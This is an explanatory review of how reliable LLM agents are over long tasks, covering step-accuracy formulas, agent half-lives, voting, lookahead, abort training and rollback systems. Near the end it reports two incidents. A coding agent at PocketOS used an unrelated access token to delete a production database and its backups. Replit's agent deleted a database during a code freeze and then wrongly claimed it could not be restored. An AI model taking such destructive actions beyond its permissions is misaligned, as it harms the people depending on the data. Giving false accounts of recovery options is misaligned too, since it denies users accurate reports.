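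The names alone therefore had a large effect. The additional failures came from badly formed actions and actions that were impossible in the current state. None of them can have been dead ends, because the robot in Blocksworld can always put the blocks back. The experiment shows that unfamiliar wording leads to more illegal actions, but not whether it would also lead models into dead ends more often in domains that have them.

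A planner's heuristic does not depend on what the facts are called. Debnath and colleagues tested how well a heuristic based on the delete relaxation ranked problems by the length of their shortest plan. Its rank correlation with the true lengths, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.89 in Blocksworld and 0.92 in a version with meaningless names. But all of these problems had plans of at most 12 steps, and a heuristic that estimates plan length well may still miss dead ends.

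Better prompts can also prevent illegal moves without preventing other failures. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners*, first published in February 2026, describes a program that finds the first illegal move in each of a model's practice plans. It then adds an example to the prompt that lists the legal moves in that position. With DeepSeek V3 and 60 practice problems, the results on 100 new problems per task changed as follows:

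| Task | Plans with only legal moves | Plans that also reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban with one box | 19% → 46% | 13% → 20% |
| Ten-by-ten maze | 20% → 40% | 16% → 21% |
| Blocksworld with five blocks | 50% → 68% | 48% → 66% |

In Sokoban, 26 per cent of the final plans were legal but did not reach the goal. Dead ends may account for some of these, but 19 per cent of final plans failed in the same way in the maze, where a player can always turn back. A legal plan can fail just by ending in the wrong place, so researchers have to replay it with a solver to find out whether any step made the goal unreachable.

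The paper also reports that the share of legal plans that entered a trap fell from 50 to 10 per cent as the number of practice problems rose to 210. But this result is for a set of Sokoban layouts that, according to the paper's appendix, contain no boxes and no irreversible moves, so it is unclear what kind of trap the plans entered.

GridProbe offers better evidence on how much the description of a problem contributes to fatal pushes. The description greatly affected whether weaker models could predict the result of a single move. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct was correct in only 28.7 per cent of cases when it received the board as text, but in 98.3 per cent when the prompt instead stated what was on the two squares ahead of the player. The model could apply the rules but usually failed to locate the relevant squares on the board.

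The two commercial models rarely had this problem. GPT-6.1 correctly predicted the result of a single move on text boards 98.2 per cent of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time. Yet 64 of their 69 failures on text boards with feedback were dead ends. The models could usually predict what a push would do to the board, but sometimes failed to detect that the resulting position had no solution.

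## How reliable must each step be, and do voting and lookahead help?

In the GridProbe tests with feedback, GPT-6.1 took a fatal step in 14 per cent of Sokoban levels, although half of the levels needed six pushes or fewer. Longer tasks require much more reliable steps. If every error is fatal and an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The longest task that it can complete with probability s is therefore

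n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | With 90% | With 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success, because it makes a tenth as many errors per step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests with short questions can make progress in AI look slower than it is. A gain of 0.9 percentage points is hard to notice on a single question, but over a long task it can turn near-certain failure into usual success.

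### Does each step stay equally reliable?

The formula assumes step accuracy stays the same throughout the task. To check this, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error when it answered without written reasoning. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so this drop was not just the result of earlier errors carrying over into later totals.

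To find the cause, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a mix of correct and wrong ones. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation had some effect. But the more wrong answers there were, the more errors the model made. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate after 100 turns of correct answers, but they also got worse when the earlier answers contained errors. So even an error that doesn't make the goal unreachable can do harm by making further errors more likely.

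This effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Written reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single response. GPT-5 could add up lists of up to 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By the formula, these lengths correspond to one error in about 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 1,940 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

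Sinha and colleagues counted a run as a failure after any mistake, even if the model later corrected it. The task lengths they report therefore show how long models can work without an error, and models that can repair their mistakes may complete longer tasks.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

On realistic tasks, it is often unclear what counts as one step. The research organisation METR instead measures the length of a task by the time a person needs for it, and estimates the length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that METR's results fit a simple rule. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, so its success rate S falls with the length t of the task like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

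S(t) = (½)^(t/T),

where T is the agent's half-life. This is the earlier formula with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and a task that the agent can complete 99 per cent of the time is only about a seventieth as long as one it can complete half the time. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute ones. A constant risk predicts 19 minutes instead of 15, which is within the margin of error.

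Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People fit the rule less well. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 per cent of 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant risk of failure would give a success rate of 0.4 per cent at 12 hours.

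In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. Hamilton used the *Weibull distribution*, which adds a shape parameter k to the rule:

S(t) = (½)^((t/T)^k).

If k = 1, the risk is constant. If k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task gets longer, and if k is above 1, it rises. The estimates were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. Newer models had longer half-lives but roughly the same k. The table shows what these values mean for agents with the same half-life:

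| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 (AI agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the half-life | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The half-life | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the half-life | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the half-life | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

For a given half-life, a falling risk thus raises an agent's chance of success on long tasks but lowers it on short ones. If an agent has a half-life of one hour, a constant risk gives it at least a 99 per cent chance of success on tasks of up to 52 seconds. With k = 0.6, this limit falls to about three seconds. Such figures are very uncertain because they lie far from most of the data. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull distribution, and Ord notes that it puts the 99 per cent length 20 times higher. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any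 general theory can predict reliability over such lengths.

A falling risk does not by itself show that agents recover from their mistakes, or that people do so more often. Ord pointed out in 2025 that the same pattern appears if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes, the other half have one of 100 minutes, and every error is fatal. The agent then succeeds on 56 per cent of 20-minute tasks. If the risk were constant, it would succeed on 10 per cent of 80-minute tasks, but it actually succeeds on 29 per cent, nearly all of them from the easier half. The risk appears to fall even though the agent never recovers from an error. Human results can show the same pattern if they combine people of different ability.

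A constant risk would not prove that agents can't recover, either. An agent that errs at 1 per cent of steps and never recovers has the same half-life as one that errs at 10 per cent of steps and corrects nine errors in ten. To measure recovery, researchers would have to replay the runs and count how many errors the agent later corrected.

### Voting on every step

One way to make steps more reliable is to ask a model for each of them several times. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, whose shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

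1. It gives a language model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but nothing else from the game so far. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
2. It discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, because such replies are more often wrong.
3. It repeats the request until one reply has k more votes than any other. It accepts that reply and uses the new position in the next request.

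The strategy specifies every move. The model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise every other turn, and in between it makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, typically got about one step in a thousand wrong, so it would have made around a thousand errors without voting. With voting at k = 3, MAKER solved the puzzle without any errors.

The effect of voting is easy to calculate if there are only two possible replies, one right and one wrong, and each vote is right with probability p independently of the others. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right reply k votes ahead. If it contains a right votes, it contains a − k wrong ones, so its probability is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ⁻ᵏ. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence that ends with the wrong reply k votes ahead and has probability pᵃ⁻ᵏ(1 − p)ᵃ. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the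 second, and this ratio is the same for every such pair. The right reply is therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the wrong one. Since one of them must eventually win,

P(right reply wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.86% | 99.998% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 31% | 23% | 12% |

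When a single vote is right 90 per cent of the time, raising the required lead by one vote divides the error rate by about nine. When it is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting makes the result worse, because it amplifies the model's most likely answer. With more than two possible replies, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no single wrong reply is more common.

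GPT-4.1-mini makes one error in a thousand moves. At that rate, requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35 per cent chance of completing all the moves, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. If votes are 90 per cent accurate, a task nine times as long needs a lead only one vote larger.

However, these calculations assume that errors are equally likely at every step. In the actual run, step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. Meyerson and colleagues show two wrong replies to it. In both, the model mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The replies gave different resulting positions, so their votes counted separately. If a model gives the same wrong reply often enough, that reply will win the vote.

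Votes can also split between replies that are equally good. MAKER counts two replies as the same only if they match exactly, which works for a puzzle with one prescribed move at each step. Many real tasks have several good next actions, or several ways of describing the same one. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge which replies are equivalent.

The million-step run also doesn't show that MAKER can avoid dead ends, because the Tower of Hanoi has none unless moves are limited. But the strategy in the prompt has no way to take back a move, and Meyerson and colleagues aimed to complete the run without errors, so in effect they treated each error as fatal.

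### When most of the votes are wrong

Pushkin and Abbé applied the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, in which pieces can't move backward. Their baseline also uses a separate request for each step, which includes the strategy and the current board but no history. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8 per cent at every step, so voting can correct nearly all of its errors. In Checkers Jumping, however, most of its replies were wrong at a few hard steps.

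Voting lowers accuracy on steps where a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If a game contains three steps that the model gets right 40 per cent of the time, and it gets all the others right, it succeeds 6.4 per cent of the time without voting. If an answer must lead by three votes to be chosen, the model succeeds 1.2 per cent of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé found that in most of the Checkers Jumping errors, the models chose a correct move but then wrote down the wrong board. In long rows of same-coloured pieces, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. The resulting board has the wrong number of squares, so it is an invalid position rather than a dead end.

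The method makes this mistake permanent. The next request contains only the incorrect board, so the model can't compare it with an earlier one and detect that a piece has disappeared. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". A model with access to the earlier boards might be able to correct its mistake, but a long history can also lead to errors. In most of Pushkin and Abbé's tests, the models did better with isolated steps than when they wrote several steps in one response.

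Their solution, LEAD, keeps the steps mostly separate but sometimes asks the model to look ahead. In the main experiments, with n pieces of each colour, it worked as follows:

1. The program asks for the next move and board n times. If all n replies agree, it accepts them.
2. If they disagree, it asks the model to write out the next eight steps, once starting from the current board and once from the board before it.
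3. The sequence that starts one board earlier has to begin with the step that the program has already accepted. If it doesn't, the program asks again.
4. Each sequence counts as one vote on the current step. The program continues until one answer leads by three votes.

Starting earlier can help because a step may be hard only when it comes first. In a game with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right 50 per cent of the time when it started there, 74 per cent when it started one step earlier, and every time when it started two steps earlier. When it started one step earlier, the failures seem to come from that earlier step, which it also got right 74 per cent of the time. If so, the sequences that pass the check in point 3 are almost always right about the hard step. The wrong answer then gets at most one of every two votes and can never take the lead.

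The table shows how often each method solved the puzzle. The version with voting accepts the first answer that leads by three votes, like MAKER:

| Model | Pieces a side | Isolated steps | Isolated steps with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
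| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 0% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Plain voting beat LEAD in one case, solving all 50 games with Qwen and 14 pieces a side while LEAD solved 42. In four other cases, LEAD solved at least 60 per cent of games and voting solved none. Longer games were not always harder. GPT-5.2 with voting solved nearly every game with 16 pieces a side but none with 15, as one would expect if the result depends on a few hard steps and not on the average error rate.

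With o4-mini and 13 pieces a side, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per game, compared with 1.5 million for voting. Voting would be unlikely to match LEAD's success rate even with more votes, because it can't correct a step at which most replies are wrong. Pushkin and Abbé also tested LEAD without some of its parts in the same setting. Its success rate fell from 76 to 28 per cent when the sequences stopped at the current step, and to zero when they all started from the current board.

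If all the isolated replies agree on a wrong answer, LEAD accepts it without looking ahead. At a step where a model is wrong 95 per cent of the time, 17 replies will all be wrong in 42 per cent of cases. For the largest games with GPT-5.2 and Qwen, the researchers therefore required 70 replies, drawn with repetition from a fixed set, to agree. LEAD also never revises a step it has accepted, so if that step was wrong, it will reject even sequences that get the step right.

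How these results apply to other tasks depends partly on how the researchers scored legal moves that weren't the best ones. This hardly matters in Checkers Jumping, where the prompt allows any legal move that doesn't lead to a losing position. Every solution has the same length because pieces can't move backward, so a legal move either makes the puzzle unsolvable or is as good as any other. In the Tower of Hanoi, a legal move can also be a harmless detour. Pushkin and Abbé don't state how they scored such moves. If they counted them as errors, the model's rate of serious errors was lower than the 8 per cent suggests.

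### How many moves before looking again?

Voting and LEAD improve the choice of each step. An agent that can observe its surroundings can also correct mistakes about the current state by looking. Carrying out several moves without looking, called *open-loop execution*, saves time and computation, but if the agent is wrong about the board, a sensible plan can lead to a dead end.

*PACE* gives an example from Sokoban. A model decides to move left three times and then up, but it has miscounted the squares, so the third move pushes a box into a corner. It could have stopped if it had looked at the board after the second move, but looking after the third would have been too late.

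*PACE* trains a 7-billion-parameter model to choose its moves and how many to make (one, two, four or eight) before it looks again. The model gets at most 15 looks in the sliding-tile puzzle and 6 in Sokoban, so an agent that looks after every move will usually run out before it reaches the goal. The model first learns moves from a solver's solutions, then learns by trial and error, with a reward for solving the puzzle within the limit.

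The researchers compared the adaptive version with the same trained model making a fixed number of moves each time, and chose the best fixed number afterwards. In the sliding-tile puzzle, the adaptive version solved 60.9 per cent of problems, compared with 45.3 per cent for a fixed three moves. In Sokoban, it solved 35.9 per cent, compared with 32.8 per cent for a fixed eight.

The gain was therefore 15.6 percentage points in the puzzle where every move is reversible and 3.1 in Sokoban, which has dead ends. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, so each test probably had 64 problems, which would make the Sokoban gain two levels. Before the trial-and-error training, the model with its best fixed number of moves had already solved 34.4 per cent, only one level fewer. The adaptive version did use fewer moves in Sokoban, 30.1 per game instead of 40.4.

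Choosing when to look didn't matter more in Sokoban, even though a wrong push there can be fatal, but the two tests also differ in other ways. With only six looks, a Sokoban player has to make many moves at a time to finish, which leaves few chances to check the board before a risky push. The model also made more moves at a time near the goal in both puzzles, and *PACE* doesn't report whether it looked more often before dangerous pushes. Although the results are good evidence that adapting the number of moves can help, they are weak evidence that it prevents fatal steps.

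Simply telling a model to choose for itself had mixed results. GPT-5.6-Terra solved 57.8 per cent of the Sokoban levels this way, compared with 43.8 per cent with the best fixed number tested. On a set of short simulated science experiments, it scored 46.3 per cent when it chose for itself and 58.2 per cent with a fixed number.

### Giving up and starting again

If an attempt costs little, an agent can abandon it after an error and start again. With a probability π of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

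1 − (1 − π)ᴷ.

With π = 0.4, five attempts give a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. This only helps if the agent can tell a successful attempt from a failed one.

In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) taught small language models to notice some of their own errors. The training data included correct solutions as well as attempts with one illegal step followed by an "abort" marker. The researchers trained the models to produce the marker but not the illegal step, so that the models would learn to recognise such steps without learning to make them. When a model produces the marker, a separate program discards the attempt and restarts from the original problem.

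They tested this on three tasks, comparing each model with one that had never learned to abort. When finding a path through a network of one-way connections, the largest models that could abort were correct 98.9 to 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.0 to 98.3 per cent for those that could not, and needed fewer than 1.1 attempts on average. In Countdown, where the model must combine three numbers to reach a target, success rose by 8.2 percentage points to about 49 per cent, with an average of 3.7 attempts. In mazes, it rose by 9.3 points, with an average of 1.7 attempts.

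These gains are much smaller than the formula suggests, because the program returns the first answer that the model does not flag as wrong. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time and that the model flags half of its failures. Of every ten attempts, four are correct, three are wrong but unflagged, and three are discarded. However many attempts the program allows, it will return a correct answer at most 4/7 of the time, or 57 per cent. In the mazes, aborting reduced the share of returned paths that went through a wall from 22.5 to 13.7 per cent, but more than 20 per cent still ended in the wrong place, which the program could not detect.

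The training examples also don't label dead ends. The researchers can identify an illegal step by checking whether a connection exists, but they might need a long search to find out whether a legal step makes the goal unreachable. A model trained on these examples may therefore follow a one-way connection into a dead end without detecting the mistake.

Repeated attempts also help little if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose a model solves half of all problems 80 per cent of the time and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is 40 per cent, so the formula predicts that ten attempts will solve more than 99 per cent of problems. They will actually solve about half, because more attempts don't help with problems the model never solves. Voting fails at the hard steps of Checkers Jumping for the same reason.

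Above all, the agent must be able to return to a state from which the goal is still reachable. Feng and colleagues could always do this, because each attempt was only text and a failed attempt left the original problem unchanged. MAKER and LEAD similarly choose between replies before they accept a move. An agent that books travel can draft and discard any number of itineraries before it buys anything. If it then spends the whole budget on a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, it can still plan the trip again, but it has no money left for the new plan.

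## How are errors undone or blocked on real computer systems?

An agent working on live accounts and databases can recover from an error only if someone has built a way to restore the earlier state. In two well-known incidents, coding agents deleted databases that companies were using. In one, the deletion also removed the backups. In the other, the database could be restored, but the agent told the user that this was impossible.

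### Two deleted databases

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which held real customers' data, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an agent that was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single deletion request, which took nine seconds. Railway required no confirmation. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that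 it also allowed deletions.

Before the request, PocketOS could have restored lost data from a recent backup. But Railway kept those backups in the same volume as the data, so the request deleted both. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

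Three days after the deletion, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). The deletion was therefore irreversible for the agent and PocketOS, but not for Railway, whose staff could do things that customers could not. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the company keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. Whether the deletion was a dead end depends on the goal. PocketOS could still get its data back, but no later recovery could give the rental firms their records in time for Saturday morning.

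People make this mistake too. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same kind of request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The PocketOS recovery makes it unclear whether "permanent" meant that nobody could undo such a deletion or only that customers could not.

The other incident took place in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor and founder of SaaStr, was building an app with the programming platform Replit's coding agent. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. It deleted the production database anyway, including records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin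 tried one and it worked, according to posts reproduced by LatestLY. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already described a rollback that covered database changes.

Replit's agent had mistaken a recoverable state for a dead end. A user who believes an agent's claim that recovery is impossible may give up on data that is still there. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either invented its answer or did not know what recovery options it had. In either case, the user still needed to try the rollback.

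Both companies changed their systems. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026) extended this delay to deletion requests sent by programs. Railway also began delaying backup deletions. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

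### Three ways to build a way back

A *snapshot* is a saved copy of a system's state. In the state graph, it adds an arrow from later states back to the saved one. Copying a whole database takes time, so some systems record only the changes. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, typically keeps up to seven days of changes. To show a user an earlier version, Neon creates a *branch* that points to the database as it was then, without copying all the data. The user can test the old version while the real database keeps running.

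A snapshot restores only what it covers. By default, a rollback in Replit leaves the database unchanged. The user has to select an option to include the development database, and restoring the production database is a separate procedure. If a rollback covers one system but not another, their records can become inconsistent. After Crane restored the three-month-old backup, the newest customers had no accounts at PocketOS, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

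A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. For example, an airline's program might mark a seat as taken and record the payment in one transaction. If it can't record the payment, the database releases the seat. Nothing becomes final until the program commits the transaction. But an airline, a hotel and a car-hire firm have separate databases, so an agent that books all three usually can't combine the bookings into one transaction.

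A *compensating action* offsets a step that can no longer be rolled back. In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga pattern*, in which each step becomes final on its own but has a compensating action. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

Kang and colleagues describe two recent systems that apply such ideas to language-model agents. SagaLLM has a model write the compensating actions when it sets up the task. STRATUS, which repairs faults in computer systems, records each action on a *stack*, a list from which the program takes the latest entry first. After each group of actions, STRATUS measures the fault's severity, and an "undo agent" reverses the group if it made the fault worse.

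Giving an agent a list of compensating actions does not necessarily make it more successful. Kang and colleagues tested a simplified version of the saga pattern on the same customer requests as their own gate, which refuses actions that it can't find a way to undo. With the saga version, average reward rose in 7 of the 18 combinations of model and request type and fell in the other 11. The strongest model's reward on airline requests fell from 0.66 to 0.57. Because this version was adapted for the experiment, the results do not show how well SagaLLM itself would do.

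### A booking that fails at the third step

Suppose an agent has €700 to book a flight for €400, a hotel for €200 and a hire car for €100. The airline charges €40 for a cancellation, and the hotel charges nothing. The agent books the flight and the hotel, then finds that no cars are left. The traveller can't do the trip without one, so the agent starts to compensate:

| Step | What the agent did | Compensating action | What remains |
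|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Booked the flight | Cancel it | A €40 fee |
| 2 | Booked the hotel and emailed its address to a colleague | Cancel the hotel and email a correction | Whatever the colleague did after reading the first email |
| 3 | Tried to hire a car | None needed | Nothing |

The agent cancels the hotel before the flight because later steps can depend on earlier ones. For example, if the hotel gave a discount to passengers on that flight, it might charge the full price once the flight was cancelled.

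The agent now has €660. If another trip with a car costs €650, the failed attempt was a recoverable error. But if the cheapest alternative costs €680, the agent can no longer afford it, though it could have at the start. Booking the flight was then a fatal step, even though every compensating action worked.

The email is harder to offset. A mail program that waits a minute before sending can still stop a message during that minute, but once the colleague has read it, the agent can only send a correction. If the colleague has already bought a non-refundable train ticket to meet the traveller, the correction won't bring the money back. The agent could have avoided both problems by checking that a car was available before booking anything, and by sending the email last.

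Compensating actions can also fail. If the hotel's website doesn't respond to a cancellation request, the agent can't tell whether it went through, so it must be able to repeat the request safely. It also needs a record of completed steps that survives a crash of its own program.

### Going back to a checkpoint

An agent that returns to an earlier state also needs to keep the right memories. It may rely on facts that are no longer true after the rollback if it remembers everything, or repeat its mistake if it remembers nothing. Two systems from August and September 2026 address this problem.

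*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the language model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the files in the agent's working folder and the agent's context, which is the conversation and tool results so far. When the agent is stuck, it can ask for a list of up to 80 checkpoints, choose one, and write a note about what went wrong. The program then restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context. It takes the results of earlier steps from a log instead of repeating those steps.

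The researchers also built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each. In one task, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a software project's history and rescue colleagues' unfinished work. That work survives only in saved versions that no longer belong to any branch of the project. Removing the passwords properly involves deleting all such versions, so the agent has to rescue the work first or it will be lost for good.

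Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program told it which requirement it had failed first. A run ended in failure after five submissions in a row had failed on the same requirement. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
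| Continue, while a second model blocks unsafe actions | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| AgentRewind | 87.8 | 51.2 |

With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's advantage over starting again could be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks, AgentRewind solved 83.1 per cent and continuing solved 78.7 per cent, a difference of four tasks. Zhuang and colleagues set no limits on time, steps or tokens, and do not report how much extra computation the rollbacks needed.

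Partial rollback was often worse than none. GPT-5.4 solved only 43.9 per cent of MettleBench tasks when AgentRewind restored the context but not the files, and 51.2 per cent when it restored both but left out the note. An agent that never went back solved 62.2 per cent. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9 per cent.

Rollback also helped agents that were already stuck. The researchers took 50 failed runs and let the agent try again from the point of failure, once with AgentRewind and once without. It completed 15 of the tasks with rollback and 4 without. The other 35 runs failed even with rollback, so being able to return to a live state did not guarantee that the agent would reach the goal.

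AgentRewind can't reverse anything outside the working folder, such as a request to another company's server. If PocketOS's agent had used it, a rewind would have restored the agent's files and context but left the volume deleted. The experiments also depended on a program that reliably alerted the agent to errors in its work, and many real tasks have no such check.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, do not leave the decision to the acting agent. Their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), works as follows:

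1. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, examines the attempt every four to eight steps, or earlier if the agent asks.
2. If the reviewer decides to go back, the model first narrows down where the error occurred. It then tries to choose the latest checkpoint at which the cause of the failure is absent, to keep as much good work as possible.
3. The program restores the environment and the agent's context. The agent keeps a separate memory of the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last one failed. This memory is meant to leave out the agent's current situation, which the rollback has changed.

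In a simulated household, for example, an agent that had to put a soap bottle on the toilet put a spray bottle there instead. After the rollback, it remembered which cabinets it had searched, looked on the countertop, and found the soap. It could probably have kept searching without the rollback, so this example doesn't show an escape from a dead end.

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on household tasks, simulated science experiments, and questions that require web search and files. The table shows the average success rate across the three benchmarks. ReAct has no recovery method, and Reflexion starts the task again with a written lesson from the first attempt:

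| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 76.5% |

On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, RIR raised success from 67.9 to 76.8 per cent. Memory alone gave 70.5 per cent and rollback alone gave 69.4, so most of the gain required both. RIR rolled back about once per task on average, but it needed nearly ten extra model calls, mostly for reviews.

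An agent can keep a wrong conclusion in memory after a rollback. In another household task, the agent had to clean a cloth but had already picked up a hand towel. It could hold only one object, so every attempt to take the cloth produced the message "Nothing happens." The agent concluded that the cloth was impossible to pick up and stored this in memory. The first three rollbacks returned to states in which it was still holding the towel. The fourth went back far enough to empty its hand, so it could have taken the cloth, but it picked up the towel again, and its memory still contained the advice to avoid the cloth. It failed after nine rollbacks and 100 steps.

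In the household and science simulations, the program restored a checkpoint by resetting the world and repeating the earlier actions. This is rarely possible outside a simulation.

### Keeping fatal steps out of reach

If an action can't be reliably undone, engineers can try to prevent the agent from taking it. Written instructions alone are not enough. PocketOS's agent had rules against destructive commands that the user had not requested, but they did not stop the deletion. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, though an explanation produced afterwards is weak evidence of why a model acted.

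A stronger method is to keep the test system separate from production. Replit now lets its agent change the development database but gives it a read-only copy of the production database. The agent can no longer delete production data directly, but a bad change it writes during development can still cause damage when a person publishes it.

PocketOS also had a separate staging environment, but the token gave the agent access to both systems. Crane complained that every Railway token effectively had full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that its website did not make this choice clear.

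Limiting a token to one environment might not have been enough. Crane needed the token to manage domains, and a token that can change the live service's domains has to work in production, where the database is. To allow domain changes but not database changes, Railway would have to limit the token by type of action, as Crane demanded. Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection for agents that offers a fixed set of tools, and writes that an agent using it can't "go rogue". But if one of those tools can delete data, an agent can still use it on the wrong database.

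Delayed deletion leaves the agent's permissions unchanged but gives people time to react. A request marks the volume as "scheduled for deletion", and the data is lost only if no user restores the volume within 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of finding out, so the delay would probably have prevented nearly all of the damage.

A *dry run* shows what an action would do without carrying it out. Railway's website lists changes to a project for the user to review and applies them only when the user clicks "deploy". PocketOS's agent bypassed this list by sending its request directly to Railway's servers, so a dry run is a safeguard only if the agent has no other way to act. The preview must also include the details the user needs to judge the action. "Delete volume 3d2c42fb" is accurate but omits that the volume contains the production database and its backups.

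### Asking a person first

Engineers can also require a person to approve certain actions. Crane wants services to ask for confirmation in a way that an agent can't complete by itself, such as by text message, since an agent can type "DELETE" into a box without a person's help.

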